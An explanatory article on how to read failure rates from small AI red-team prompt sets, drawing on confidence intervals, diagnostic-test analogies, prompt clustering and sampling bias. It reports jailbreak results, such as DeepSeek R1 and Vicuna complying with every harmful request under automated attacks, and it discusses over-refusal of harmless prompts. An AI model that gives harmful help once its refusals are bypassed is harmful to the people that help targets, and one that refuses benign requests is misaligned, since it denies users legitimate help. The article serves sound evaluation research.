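# What small adversarial prompt sets can and cannot show about model safety

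## How a red-team score is made, and what diagnostic testing offers

In AI red teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, such as help with fraud or with a weapon, before someone with worse intentions does. Testers traditionally wanted examples of what could go wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that testers increasingly also want to measure the share of attacks that worked. That share is often based on 50 or 100 requests, and the most quotable results are perfect scores, where a model refused 100 of 100 requests or failed 50 of 50. Medicine has well-developed methods for judging how much a test result shows, and much of that approach applies to these scores.

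### One score from start to finish

On 31 January 2025, the networking company Cisco, working with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, published a safety test of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese startup. R1 failed on all 50 requests, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model "failed every single test".

Nearly all tests that produce such a figure follow the same steps. They start with a prompt set, which is a fixed list of harmful requests. Cisco's team drew 50 at random from *HarmBench*, a public collection by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024). An optional attack then rewrites each request to try to get past the model's refusals. Cisco used an automated attack. (The 50 items were plain harmful requests, although Fortune described them as common "jailbreak" prompts, meaning trick questions. The trickery came from the attack.) The request then goes to the target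 system, which is the model together with its settings, its standing instructions and any filters around it. Cisco ran R1 with its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, at zero. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the system's response is a failure, meaning that it gives the harmful help. Cisco combined automatic detection of refusals with human checks. The failure rate, which research papers usually call the attack success rate, is the share of requests that ended in a failure. Cisco's whole test cost less than $50.

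Chouldechova and colleagues put the same chain into symbols. Let P be a harmful request, τ the rewriting, L the target system and J the judge, which returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n requests and one response to each,

failure rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all n requests, of J(L(τ(P)); P).

A test without an attack is the special case in which τ leaves the request unchanged. Much of the score depends on the testers, who choose P, τ, J and the settings inside L. One of these settings is the maximum response length, which Mazeika and colleagues found could change the failure rate by up to 30% under a simple judge used in earlier studies.

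Removing the attacks from a benchmark makes it a different test, even if the name stays the same, so "a HarmBench score" could refer to either of two tests. Mazeika and colleagues ran the requests through a battery of attacks. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* data covers 400 requests put directly to 81 models, with no attack and a different judge. It marks the set as saturated, which roughly means that current models do too well on it for the scores to distinguish them.

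Many tests allow several tries per request and count the model as having failed the request if any try works. The resulting "attack success rate" is a share of requests, and the share of individual tries that succeeded may be far lower. Cisco defined its rate as the percentage of behaviours for which it found a successful attack, so R1's 100% does not mean that it complied at every attempt.

### How big the sets are

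Many commonly used public prompt sets have a few hundred requests or fewer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that the most reused set was AdvBench, which has 520 requests. HarmBench has 510, though most people give its size as 400 because they leave out the 110 that involve images and count only the text-only ones. StrongREJECT, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), has 313. MaliciousInstruct has 100, and so does the harmful half of *JailbreakBench* (2024).

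Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that most evaluations covered under 100 distinct behaviours, with some studies using 40, 42, 43 or 50. Recent papers still use small sets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 AdvBench requests, a subset from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the 100 requests from JailbreakBench "for efficiency".

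Computing time matters when deciding how many requests to test. One of the stronger attacks in the HarmBench study took 20 minutes on a high-end chip to produce one test case against a small model. At that speed, running that one attack on one model would take about 17 hours for 50 requests and more than five days for 400.

### What "100 of 100" can mean

A perfect score can mean either that the model refused every request or that every attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues got both results in one experiment, with the same 50 requests and the same judge. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, had no failures when they made the requests plainly. Vicuna, another older open model, failed on all 50 under one of the eight attacks they tried.

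A single confirmed failure proves that a model can fail, and further failures add information about how easily. Refusals cannot prove that failure is impossible, however many there are. A result with no observed failures also depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model fail, so it is much weaker evidence of safety if they used plain requests than if they used attacks.

A clean result may not be good news, because a model that refused every request, however harmless, would also score 100 refusals out of 100. JailbreakBench therefore pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones on the same topics. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) builds its safety index from two rates, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

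### What happened and what follows from it

"R1 failed on these 50 requests" describes a test result, and it is true if the judge was right. But few people care about those 50 requests for their own sake, and the next claim is usually an inference about requests that nobody tested.

Cisco's write-up shows how easily a description of the tested prompts can turn into an inference about the untested ones. The team tested 50 of 400 requests, covering six of the benchmark's seven categories, and then reported that there was "not a single prompt from the HarmBench set" that R1 had turned away. That is wrong as a description, since 350 prompts went untested, but reasonable as an inference. The 50 were drawn at random, and a model that fails on 50 random items from a list very probably fails on most of the rest (confidence bounds can estimate how many). The result can't be extended to the requests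 that real criminals would make, because the list is not a random sample of those. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised the model's safety, but a count of failures is no evidence about why they happened.

The inference from a clean result is even shakier, and the untested cases include further responses to the same requests. Most models choose their words partly by chance, so one refusal does not guarantee another. After Llama 2 produced no failures on the 50 plain requests, Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times at the same temperature, again with no attack. The same judge found at least one failure on half of the requests. In what they call an informal reading of the responses, the team put the figure at about 42%. The first result, 0 failures in 50 responses, was accurate but poorly predicted the results of the next 5,000.

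Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish evaluative claims, such as the claim that a system is safe or safer than another. They compare these to claims about a drug trial. The survival rate among the participants describes only those participants. To say that the drug works, a researcher has to infer something about future patients. To call it the better treatment, the researcher also has to argue that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. Calling a model safe requires the same two arguments in addition to a score.

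### The diagnostic test

A drug trial is a good parallel for comparing attacks or defences. Scoring a single model is more like running a diagnostic test, because the aim is to tell safe models from unsafe ones, as a diagnostic test tells healthy patients from sick ones.

In an invented example, a clinic gives 1,000 people a quick swab test for an infection. It also sends a sample from each person to a laboratory for a slow, expensive culture. The culture is the reference standard, meaning the best available way to determine who is infected.

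| | Infected (culture) | Not infected (culture) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swab positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Swab negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Both are needed, because a swab that came back positive for everybody would have perfect sensitivity but could not distinguish infected people from uninfected people.

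Prevalence is the share of people tested who are infected, and it affects how likely a result is to be right, even when the swab stays the same. In this clinic prevalence is 10%, and 90 of the 135 positives are right, or two in three. If only 1% of those tested were infected, about 15% of positives would be right, because false alarms from the healthy majority would far outnumber the correct positives. Negative results become less reliable as prevalence rises. About 1% of people with a negative result in this clinic are infected, but nearly 10% would be if half of those tested had the infection.

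### Two tests in one

A red-team score involves two diagnostic tests. The prompt set, along with any attack, tests the model, and within that test the judge tests each response.

| | Judge | Prompt set |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | One response | One model with its settings |
| The "disease" | The response gives harmful help | The model fails more often than is acceptable |
| A positive result | The judge marks a failure | The test turns up a failure, or more than an agreed number |
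| Reference standard | Careful human labels | None directly; the nearest substitute is a model known to be unsafe |
| Sensitivity | Share of real failures marked | Share of unsafe models exposed |
| Specificity | Share of harmless responses cleared | Share of acceptable models cleared |
| Prevalence | Share of responses that are real failures | Share of unsafe models among those tested |

Researchers can fill in the four cells for judges. Wan and colleagues had one author label 1,040 responses by hand and found 48 failures. A simple rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a failure caught 41 of the 48, a sensitivity of 85%, and cleared 965 of the other 992, a specificity of 97%. The reference standard is one person's reading, and Wan and colleagues decline to call it the truth. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) draws on a set of 400 responses,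 each labelled by a majority vote of three people.

For prompt sets, most cells of the diagnostic table are empty. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats a red-team procedure much like a diagnostic test, asking how often it elicits harm from a model with elevated risk and how often from a model with acceptable risk. The first rate corresponds to sensitivity, and the second to 100% minus specificity. Estimating either rate requires models whose condition the tester already knows, but there is no reference test for models comparable to the laboratory culture used to confirm an infection. Elevated risk is also less well defined than infection, which a person either has or doesn't. Almost any model fails sometimes, so somebody has to decide how often is too often.

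The two levels matter because each raises different doubts about a score. The judge may have marked responses incorrectly, while the prompt set may have too few prompts, a poor selection method, the wrong mix of easy and hard cases, or too little power to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. A comparison between two models depends on both levels, since a judge may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. A clean result, like a negative medical test, is reassuring only to the extent that the test was likely to detect a problem if there was one.

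### Where the analogy strains

Attackers choose the cases in a red-team test and, unlike germs, can adapt to how the test is run. In a public contest that the testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, had any success. The 2.8% rate therefore applies to that group of people, and the successful quarter alone would have had a higher rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that open-ended red teaming also changes the test distribution as testers discover new attacks. A clinic can estimate how common an infection is among its patients and expect the figure to hold for a while, but nobody can make a similar estimate for the attacks a model will face next year.

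Red-teaming also differs from a blood test in that a developer can train a model on a public prompt set, either on purpose or because the prompts ended up in the training data. To limit this, Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on HarmBench's test items, and Gray Swan keeps its own items private. It is hard to tell how much such training affects scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares results on 1,300 published prompts with results on 145 newly written ones, for models that screen out dangerous requests. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, did 57.2 percentage points worse on the new prompts. We would expect such a gap if the model had learned the public prompts rather than how to recognize dangerous requests. But the new prompts also stated the harm less openly, so some of the gap may be because they were harder.

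## What a perfect score on 100 prompts says about the failure rate

Suppose a model refuses all 100 prompts in a test. The testers drew the prompts at random from a large pool, the developer never trained the model on them, and the judge makes no mistakes. The model's failure rate across the pool could still be well above zero, because 100 draws can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts. A short calculation puts a limit on how high the rate could be. Doctors have used it for decades to assess the risk of operations that have not yet gone wrong.

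### From no failures to an upper bound

Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that the model fails on a request drawn at random from the pool. The chance that it passes one request is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next, the chance that it passes all n requests is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 100, this is 0.99^100, or 37%, so a model that fails on 1% of requests would get a perfect score in more than a third of such tests. With p at 5%, the chance falls to 0.6%, so a perfect score makes a failure rate of 5% hard to believe.

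The upper bound lies between those two values. By convention it is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails none of 100 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would produce no failures.

This calculation can be approximated in one's head. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They wanted surgeons to remember it when they read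 of a zero complication rate, and when they had not yet had a disaster of their own with a procedure.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the failure rate of a model that fails every time. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is p^n. Setting that to 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.05^(1/n), which is 94.2% for 50 failures in 50 prompts.

| Prompts tested | No failures: true rate may be as high as | Rule of three | All failures: true rate is at least | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% |
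|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 86.1% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 94.2% | 61% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 97.05% | 37% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 99.40% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 99.90% | practically 0 |

DeepSeek R1 failed on all 50 requests, and because they came from a list of only 400, we can put a slightly tighter bound on its failure rate. If R1 would have resisted 22 or more of the 400, there would be less than a 5% chance that a random 50 included none of them. So, with 95% confidence, the same attack would have worked on at least 379 of the 400, provided that Cisco chose the 50 by simple random sampling.

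Ruling out a low failure rate takes many prompts, even when the model never fails. The upper bound on the failure rate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of prompts, so showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes about ten times as many prompts as showing that it fails less than once in 100. Kaur puts the numbers at 2,995 and 299. No failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts would put the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That might be low enough for rude language but might not be for help with a weapon. A model that fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench.

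One failure in 100 prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 2.95% to about 4.7%, a smaller change than people might expect. A developer can advertise a perfect score but not a score of 99, even though the two results are statistically similar.

The 95% means that a tester who always computes the bound this way will set it too low at most one time in 20, whatever the true failure rates are. Saying there is a 95% probability that a particular model's true rate is below 2.95% requires an additional assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test.

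### Why the usual error bars vanish

Many evaluation reports compute their error bars from the standard error. With p̂ as the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The standard 95% confidence interval for a failure rate is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of prompts. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. For 50 failures in 100, the formula gives 50% plus or minus 9.8 percentage points, which is reasonable. For no failures in 100, p̂ is zero, so the square root is too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For 50 failures in 50, it runs from 100% to 100%.

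The formula uses the observed failure rate to estimate how much results would vary from one test to the next, so when the observed rate is zero, it estimates no variation. That would be correct if the true rate were exactly zero, but the test has not shown this. The formula also fails with one, two or three failures in 100, because the lower end of the interval is then below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate.

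*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency medicine journal, pointed out that the common approximate methods for calculating confidence intervals do not work when a study finds no adverse events. It added that such studies often left the interval out.

Treating an observed rate of zero as the true rate can badly distort later calculations. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a diagnostic test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is 0 in 13,000, every positive result is correct, but if it is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% are.

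### Three better intervals

Statisticians often call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses the true probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. It contains every failure rate that the data do not rule out. When there are no failures, its upper end has the same form as the bound derived above. But a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the upper end for 100 refusals is 3.62% instead of 2.95%. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

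The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but repairs the faulty step. For each candidate rate p, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, computing the standard error from p itself and not from the observed rate. The ends of the interval are the solutions of

(p̂ − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n.

When p̂ is zero, the solutions are p = 0 and p = 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For n = 100, the upper end is 3.70%.

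A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k failures in n prompts, the updated distribution is the beta distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point.

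| Method (two-sided 95%) | 0 failures in 100 | 50 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard-error formula | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

The Bayesian interval for 100 refusals excludes a failure rate of zero because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the distribution, even though zero is the most plausible rate. A one-sided Bayesian bound includes zero and comes to 2.92%, almost the same as the exact bound of 2.95%. Someone who considered all failure rates equally plausible before the test would therefore be nearly right to say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2.95%.

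### How the methods perform in simulations

Researchers can check a method for computing intervals by simulation, because they set the true failure rate themselves. They generate many artificial test results, compute an interval from each, and measure the share of intervals that contain the true rate. This share is called the coverage, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the whole process five times. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, also contained it too rarely. Wilson and Bayesian intervals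 came close to their stated coverage at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide, so they contained the true rate more often than stated. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

The design that produced this 2.5-point shortfall favours the usual formula. The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where safety scores tend to be, but the simulation spread true rates evenly across the whole range, so few fell near either end. The design also favours the Bayesian interval, which assumes the same uniform distribution that the simulated rates came from. Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions too, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual formula.

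Arawjo (2026) ran a harsher test in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* while developing evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. Arawjo simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of sample size and pass rate, using 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within ten points of either end. Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks, treating the full benchmark score as the true value.

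| Method | Average coverage, simulated data | Worst single case | Average coverage, real benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys (a Bayesian interval) | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The usual formula's worst case is about what one would expect when the true rate is 2% or 98% and the test is so short that most runs give a perfect score, because every perfect score then produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Larger tests helped, but with 100 items the formula's average coverage was still only 91.3%, and coverage can be much lower at particular failure rates. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, 37% of tests on 100 prompts would show no failures, so the usual interval would miss the true rate at least that often.

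Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data. The Jeffreys interval did about as well, but Arawjo did not choose it, mainly to keep the methods in the evalstats package non-Bayesian. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests of fewer than 100 items, and evalstats reports no statistics for tests of fewer than 15.

Kaur asks developers to report Clopper-Pearson intervals, which were wider than necessary in the simulations. That choice is defensible in safety work because Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, while Wilson achieves it only on average and sometimes falls to about 91%. For a clean result on 100 prompts, replacing the usual formula matters far more than which alternative is used. The upper ends of the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and Wilson's is higher.

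### Whether to use what is already known

A uniform prior treats failure rates of 90% and 1% as equally plausible, which few people would believe about a recent model from a careful developer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022, an online copy of a 2002 article) argues for using real prior knowledge in the calculation whenever the event of interest has not yet happened. One reason is that priors meant to express no opinion can give different results. The Jeffreys prior is also a standard choice, but it gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. One hundred refusals are so little data that switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the one-sided upper bound by a third, from 2.9% to 1.9%.

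The article also warns against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. In the rare-condition example above, a test with no false positives in 13,000 people could, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate as high as 3 in 13,000. Using that rate would imply that only 1.7% of positive results are correct, and a doctor who used it out of caution might dismiss a patient who really was ill. Likewise, the 2.95% upper bound is a poor forecast of how often a model will fail. Under a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after 100 refusals is only about 1%.

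Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors because good prior information is often missing and an arbitrary choice can introduce bias. This worry seems especially apt for safety claims, since a developer who wants a low estimated failure rate could get one by choosing a prior that favors low rates, perhaps based on tests of an earlier model that behaved differently. Prior knowledge is still worth using for internal decisions, but a published result that relies on it should also include a bound that anyone can compute from the counts.

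### When the prompts resemble each other

The analysis so far assumes that the prompts are independent, but in real prompt sets they often aren't. Kaur notes that authors tend to write prompts from a modest number of templates and then paraphrase them. If a set contains ten versions of a template that the model recognizes as suspicious, the model will probably refuse all ten, and the last nine refusals add little information to the first.

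Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, r. It is 0 when two prompts from the same template behave no more alike than two prompts from different templates. It is 1 when prompts from the same template always give the same result. With m prompts per template, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r,

and dividing the number of prompts by it gives an effective sample size. Take 100 prompts written from 10 templates, with r = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. Putting 27 into the formula for a clean result raises the upper bound from 2.95% to about 10.5%.

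That figure is only a rough guide. The design effect corrects the variance of an observed rate, and nothing guarantees that it also gives the right probability of seeing no failures at all. A beta-binomial model deals with this directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread determined by r, and then treats the prompts within a template as independent draws at that rate. The chance that one template produces no failures in m prompts is

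b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1),

where a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r. Raising this to the power of 10, for 10 templates, and solving for the p that makes the result 0.05 gives the upper bound.

| r | Effective sample size | Bound from the effective sample size | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
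| 0.3 | 27 | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The two methods give the same bound at the extremes, but in between the shortcut's bound is too high. Under both, a clean result is weaker evidence when the prompts are similar, and a modest correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the bound even under the better model. Kaur likewise calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic, and advises reporting the exact interval on the actual counts alongside a beta-binomial interval or something comparable.

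Testers would do better to write new templates than more versions of the same ones. With 1,000 prompts from 10 templates and r = 0.3, the beta-binomial bound is still about 3.2%, roughly ten times the 0.3% that 1,000 independent prompts would give.

A clean result also can't be used to estimate r, because without any failures there is no way to see whether they come in clumps. The tester has to estimate r from another test, such as the same prompts run on a weaker model, or assume a worst case. The common correction for clustered data, which adjusts the standard error, doesn't help because the adjusted standard error is also zero after a clean result. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered data, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters achieved the right coverage across sample sizes. That method puts a prior on the strength of the clustering, so its answer after a clean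 result will depend heavily on that prior.

### Prompts, responses and campaigns

All these formulas need a value for n, the number of independent trials. Testers might count each response, prompt, template or whole attack campaign as one trial. The right trial unit isn't always obvious, and a poor choice can make a small test look large.

Sending each of 100 prompts to a model five times produces 500 responses. Treating them as 500 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but five responses to one prompt form a cluster, as ten versions of one template do, and are usually more strongly correlated. Repetition can show how often the model fails on prompts it usually refuses, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2, but it cannot show how the model would respond to a new prompt.

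Failure rates per prompt and per response can also differ a great deal. Suppose each of a model's responses has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. If testers sample five responses per prompt and count the prompt as failed when any of them fails, the rate per prompt is 4.9%. With 100 responses per prompt, the same model's rate would be 63%.

Kaur recounts that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model since replaced by later ones, reported results on a held-out set of 328 prompts. In four cases, Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting by prompt, that is 4 of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur calls this "a genuinely informative statement", and few published safety results are as easy to turn into an interval.

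However, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not report how many were harmful. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card reported that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which rules out both 4 and 20 and suggests that failures clustered by prompt.

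Kaur argues that the failure rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. That seems right for someone who asks once. But an attacker can repeat the prompt, which makes the chance of at least one failure in five tries more relevant. A report can cover both cases by giving both figures.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, reported that in an internal red-team evaluation the new model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. Readers cannot compute a confidence interval from that ratio without the underlying counts. Kaur's preliminary review of nine disclosures from leading developers, including the Claude 2 model card, found exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one result. None of the nine disclosures reported how strongly results were correlated.

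In a campaign, an expert may send a model 100 messages, adjusting each in light of the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages depend on each other. An independent repeat would have to start afresh with a different operator or random seed. With n = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so one failed campaign, however long, shows only that such campaigns succeed less than 95% of the time. Five independent failed campaigns would lower the bound to 45%. Those five failures may still be strong evidence of safety if such campaigns nearly always break unsafe models and rarely break safe ones, but that argument depends on likelihood ratios, which the bound does not take into account.

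### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for the chance involved in drawing the prompts. It applies to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test and sent to the same target system. For many prompt sets, it is hard to say what "the same way" means. Nobody drew AdvBench at random from a larger collection of harmful requests. A tester who runs all 520 prompts knows the result on AdvBench itself and has no sampling error to report, at least for one response per prompt. The interval is meaningful only if the reader imagines a larger pool of requests that the same people might have written by the same method.

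The 2.95% bound also assumes that the testers would have reported the result whatever it was. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 1%, and a developer runs five separate sets of 100 prompts. The chance that the model refuses every prompt in at least one set is about 90%. A developer who publishes only that set can truthfully report 100 refusals in 100, but the bound will no longer have its stated error rate.

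Differences between the test and actual use can be far larger than anything in the tables above. Kaur gives a simple argument that a clean result alone sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails on only one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test pool but makes up almost all of what users send. The test will nearly always come out clean, even though the model fails nearly every time somebody uses it. Real cases are unlikely to be so extreme, but ruling out such a case takes evidence about how the test prompts relate to real requests. Using 3,000 prompts from the same pool instead of 100 would lower the bound to 0.1% without providing any of that evidence.

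## How the prompts were chosen

A confidence bound on a failure rate applies to the pool the prompts came from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Many prompt sets lack the identifiable frame that medical studies usually have, such as everyone who came to one clinic with chest pain in a given year.

### Where prompts come from

| Source of the prompts | What a random sample of them would represent |
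|---|---|
| Experts or paid writers | Requests these writers would produce under the same instructions |
| A language model | Requests this model would generate from the same instructions |
| A larger benchmark | That benchmark, including its flaws |
| Real traffic | What the users of one service asked during one period |
| Attacks that worked before | The weak points of the model that failed, at that time |

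*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a clear sampling frame. MLCommons hired suppliers to write prompts, then randomly drew two sets of 12,000 from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard category. A score on one set therefore supports a strict statistical inference about the pool, but not about prompts from criminals, who may write differently from the suppliers.

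Prompts can also be chosen systematically from an existing benchmark. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) drew 150 prompts from Do-Not-Answer by stratified sampling, which samples separately from each group of prompts, and fixed the random seed so that the draw could be repeated. The sample represents Do-Not-Answer, so it represents real requests only as far as that benchmark does.

Prompts drawn from real traffic have the most natural claim to being representative. Chouldechova and colleagues give the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system as an example of a meaningful population, because the failure rate on them describes how the system behaves in real use. But determined attackers may be so rare that 100 real requests include none of theirs. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, suggest picking suitable cases by hand from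 public collections of chats. That would make the prompts more realistic, but it would give up the random selection that makes traffic useful as a sampling frame.

The way prompts are collected affects scores even when benchmarks start from the same definition of harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on prompts from five benchmarks, all of which derive their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. When the prompt set changed and the judge stayed the same, a model's failure rate typically varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. HarmEval, one of the five, includes only prompts that an automatic toxicity detector scored above a threshold. This filter favours requests that sound nasty over dangerous but polite ones.

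### Clearly sick patients and healthy volunteers

Medical researchers have measured how choosing convenient cases affects a result. The easiest way to evaluate a new diagnostic test is to try it on people who certainly have the disease and on healthy volunteers. Severe cases are easy to detect, which raises the measured sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have the other complaints that cause false alarms, which raises the measured specificity. Doctors, however, use the test on patients with mild or ambiguous symptoms.

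Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests. They summarized each test's accuracy by its diagnostic odds ratio:

sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity) × specificity/(1 − specificity).

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Studies that used a diseased group and a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling 16 gives 48, so the test would appear to have about 87% sensitivity and specificity instead of 80%.

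A larger follow-up in 2006 covered 487 studies and estimated the ratio for designs that compare severe cases with healthy controls at 4.9, but only five of the studies used that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The overstatement was large for one of the two tests involved and much smaller for the other. A later analysis of 705 studies found that this kind of design had no significant average effect and that its effects varied widely between tests. The mechanism is well understood, but dividing a published odds ratio by three would not reliably correct it.

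A model that refuses some requests and answers others is also sorting cases into harmful and harmless. A prompt set of blatant crimes and plainly innocent questions resembles the study with severe cases and healthy volunteers, and a model that reacts only to alarming words could do very well on it. Harmless prompts that look dangerous are better controls. Beyer and colleagues cite a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop, from XSTest, a set that tests for needless refusals.

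### Keeping the prompts that worked

Red-teamers save the prompts that broke a model, and some test sets consist of these prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming, describes two precedents. In DynaBench, people write items that fool current models. In adversarial filtering, researchers select items that are difficult for a particular model. Both methods keep a test hard as models improve, but the score then includes failures that the items were chosen to produce.

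Suppose testers try 1,000 candidate prompts on models A and B, and each model fails on 100 of them. The testers publish the 100 prompts that A failed on as a benchmark and score both models using the responses they already have. A necessarily fails on all 100. B fails on all 100 if it failed on the same prompts as A, on none if there was no overlap, and on about 10 if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. In that last case, the benchmark would show a failure rate of 100% for A and about 10% for B, although both failed on 10% of the candidates. The lower confidence bound of 97% that normally goes with 100 failures in 100 would be meaningless here, because the prompts were selected for A's failures.

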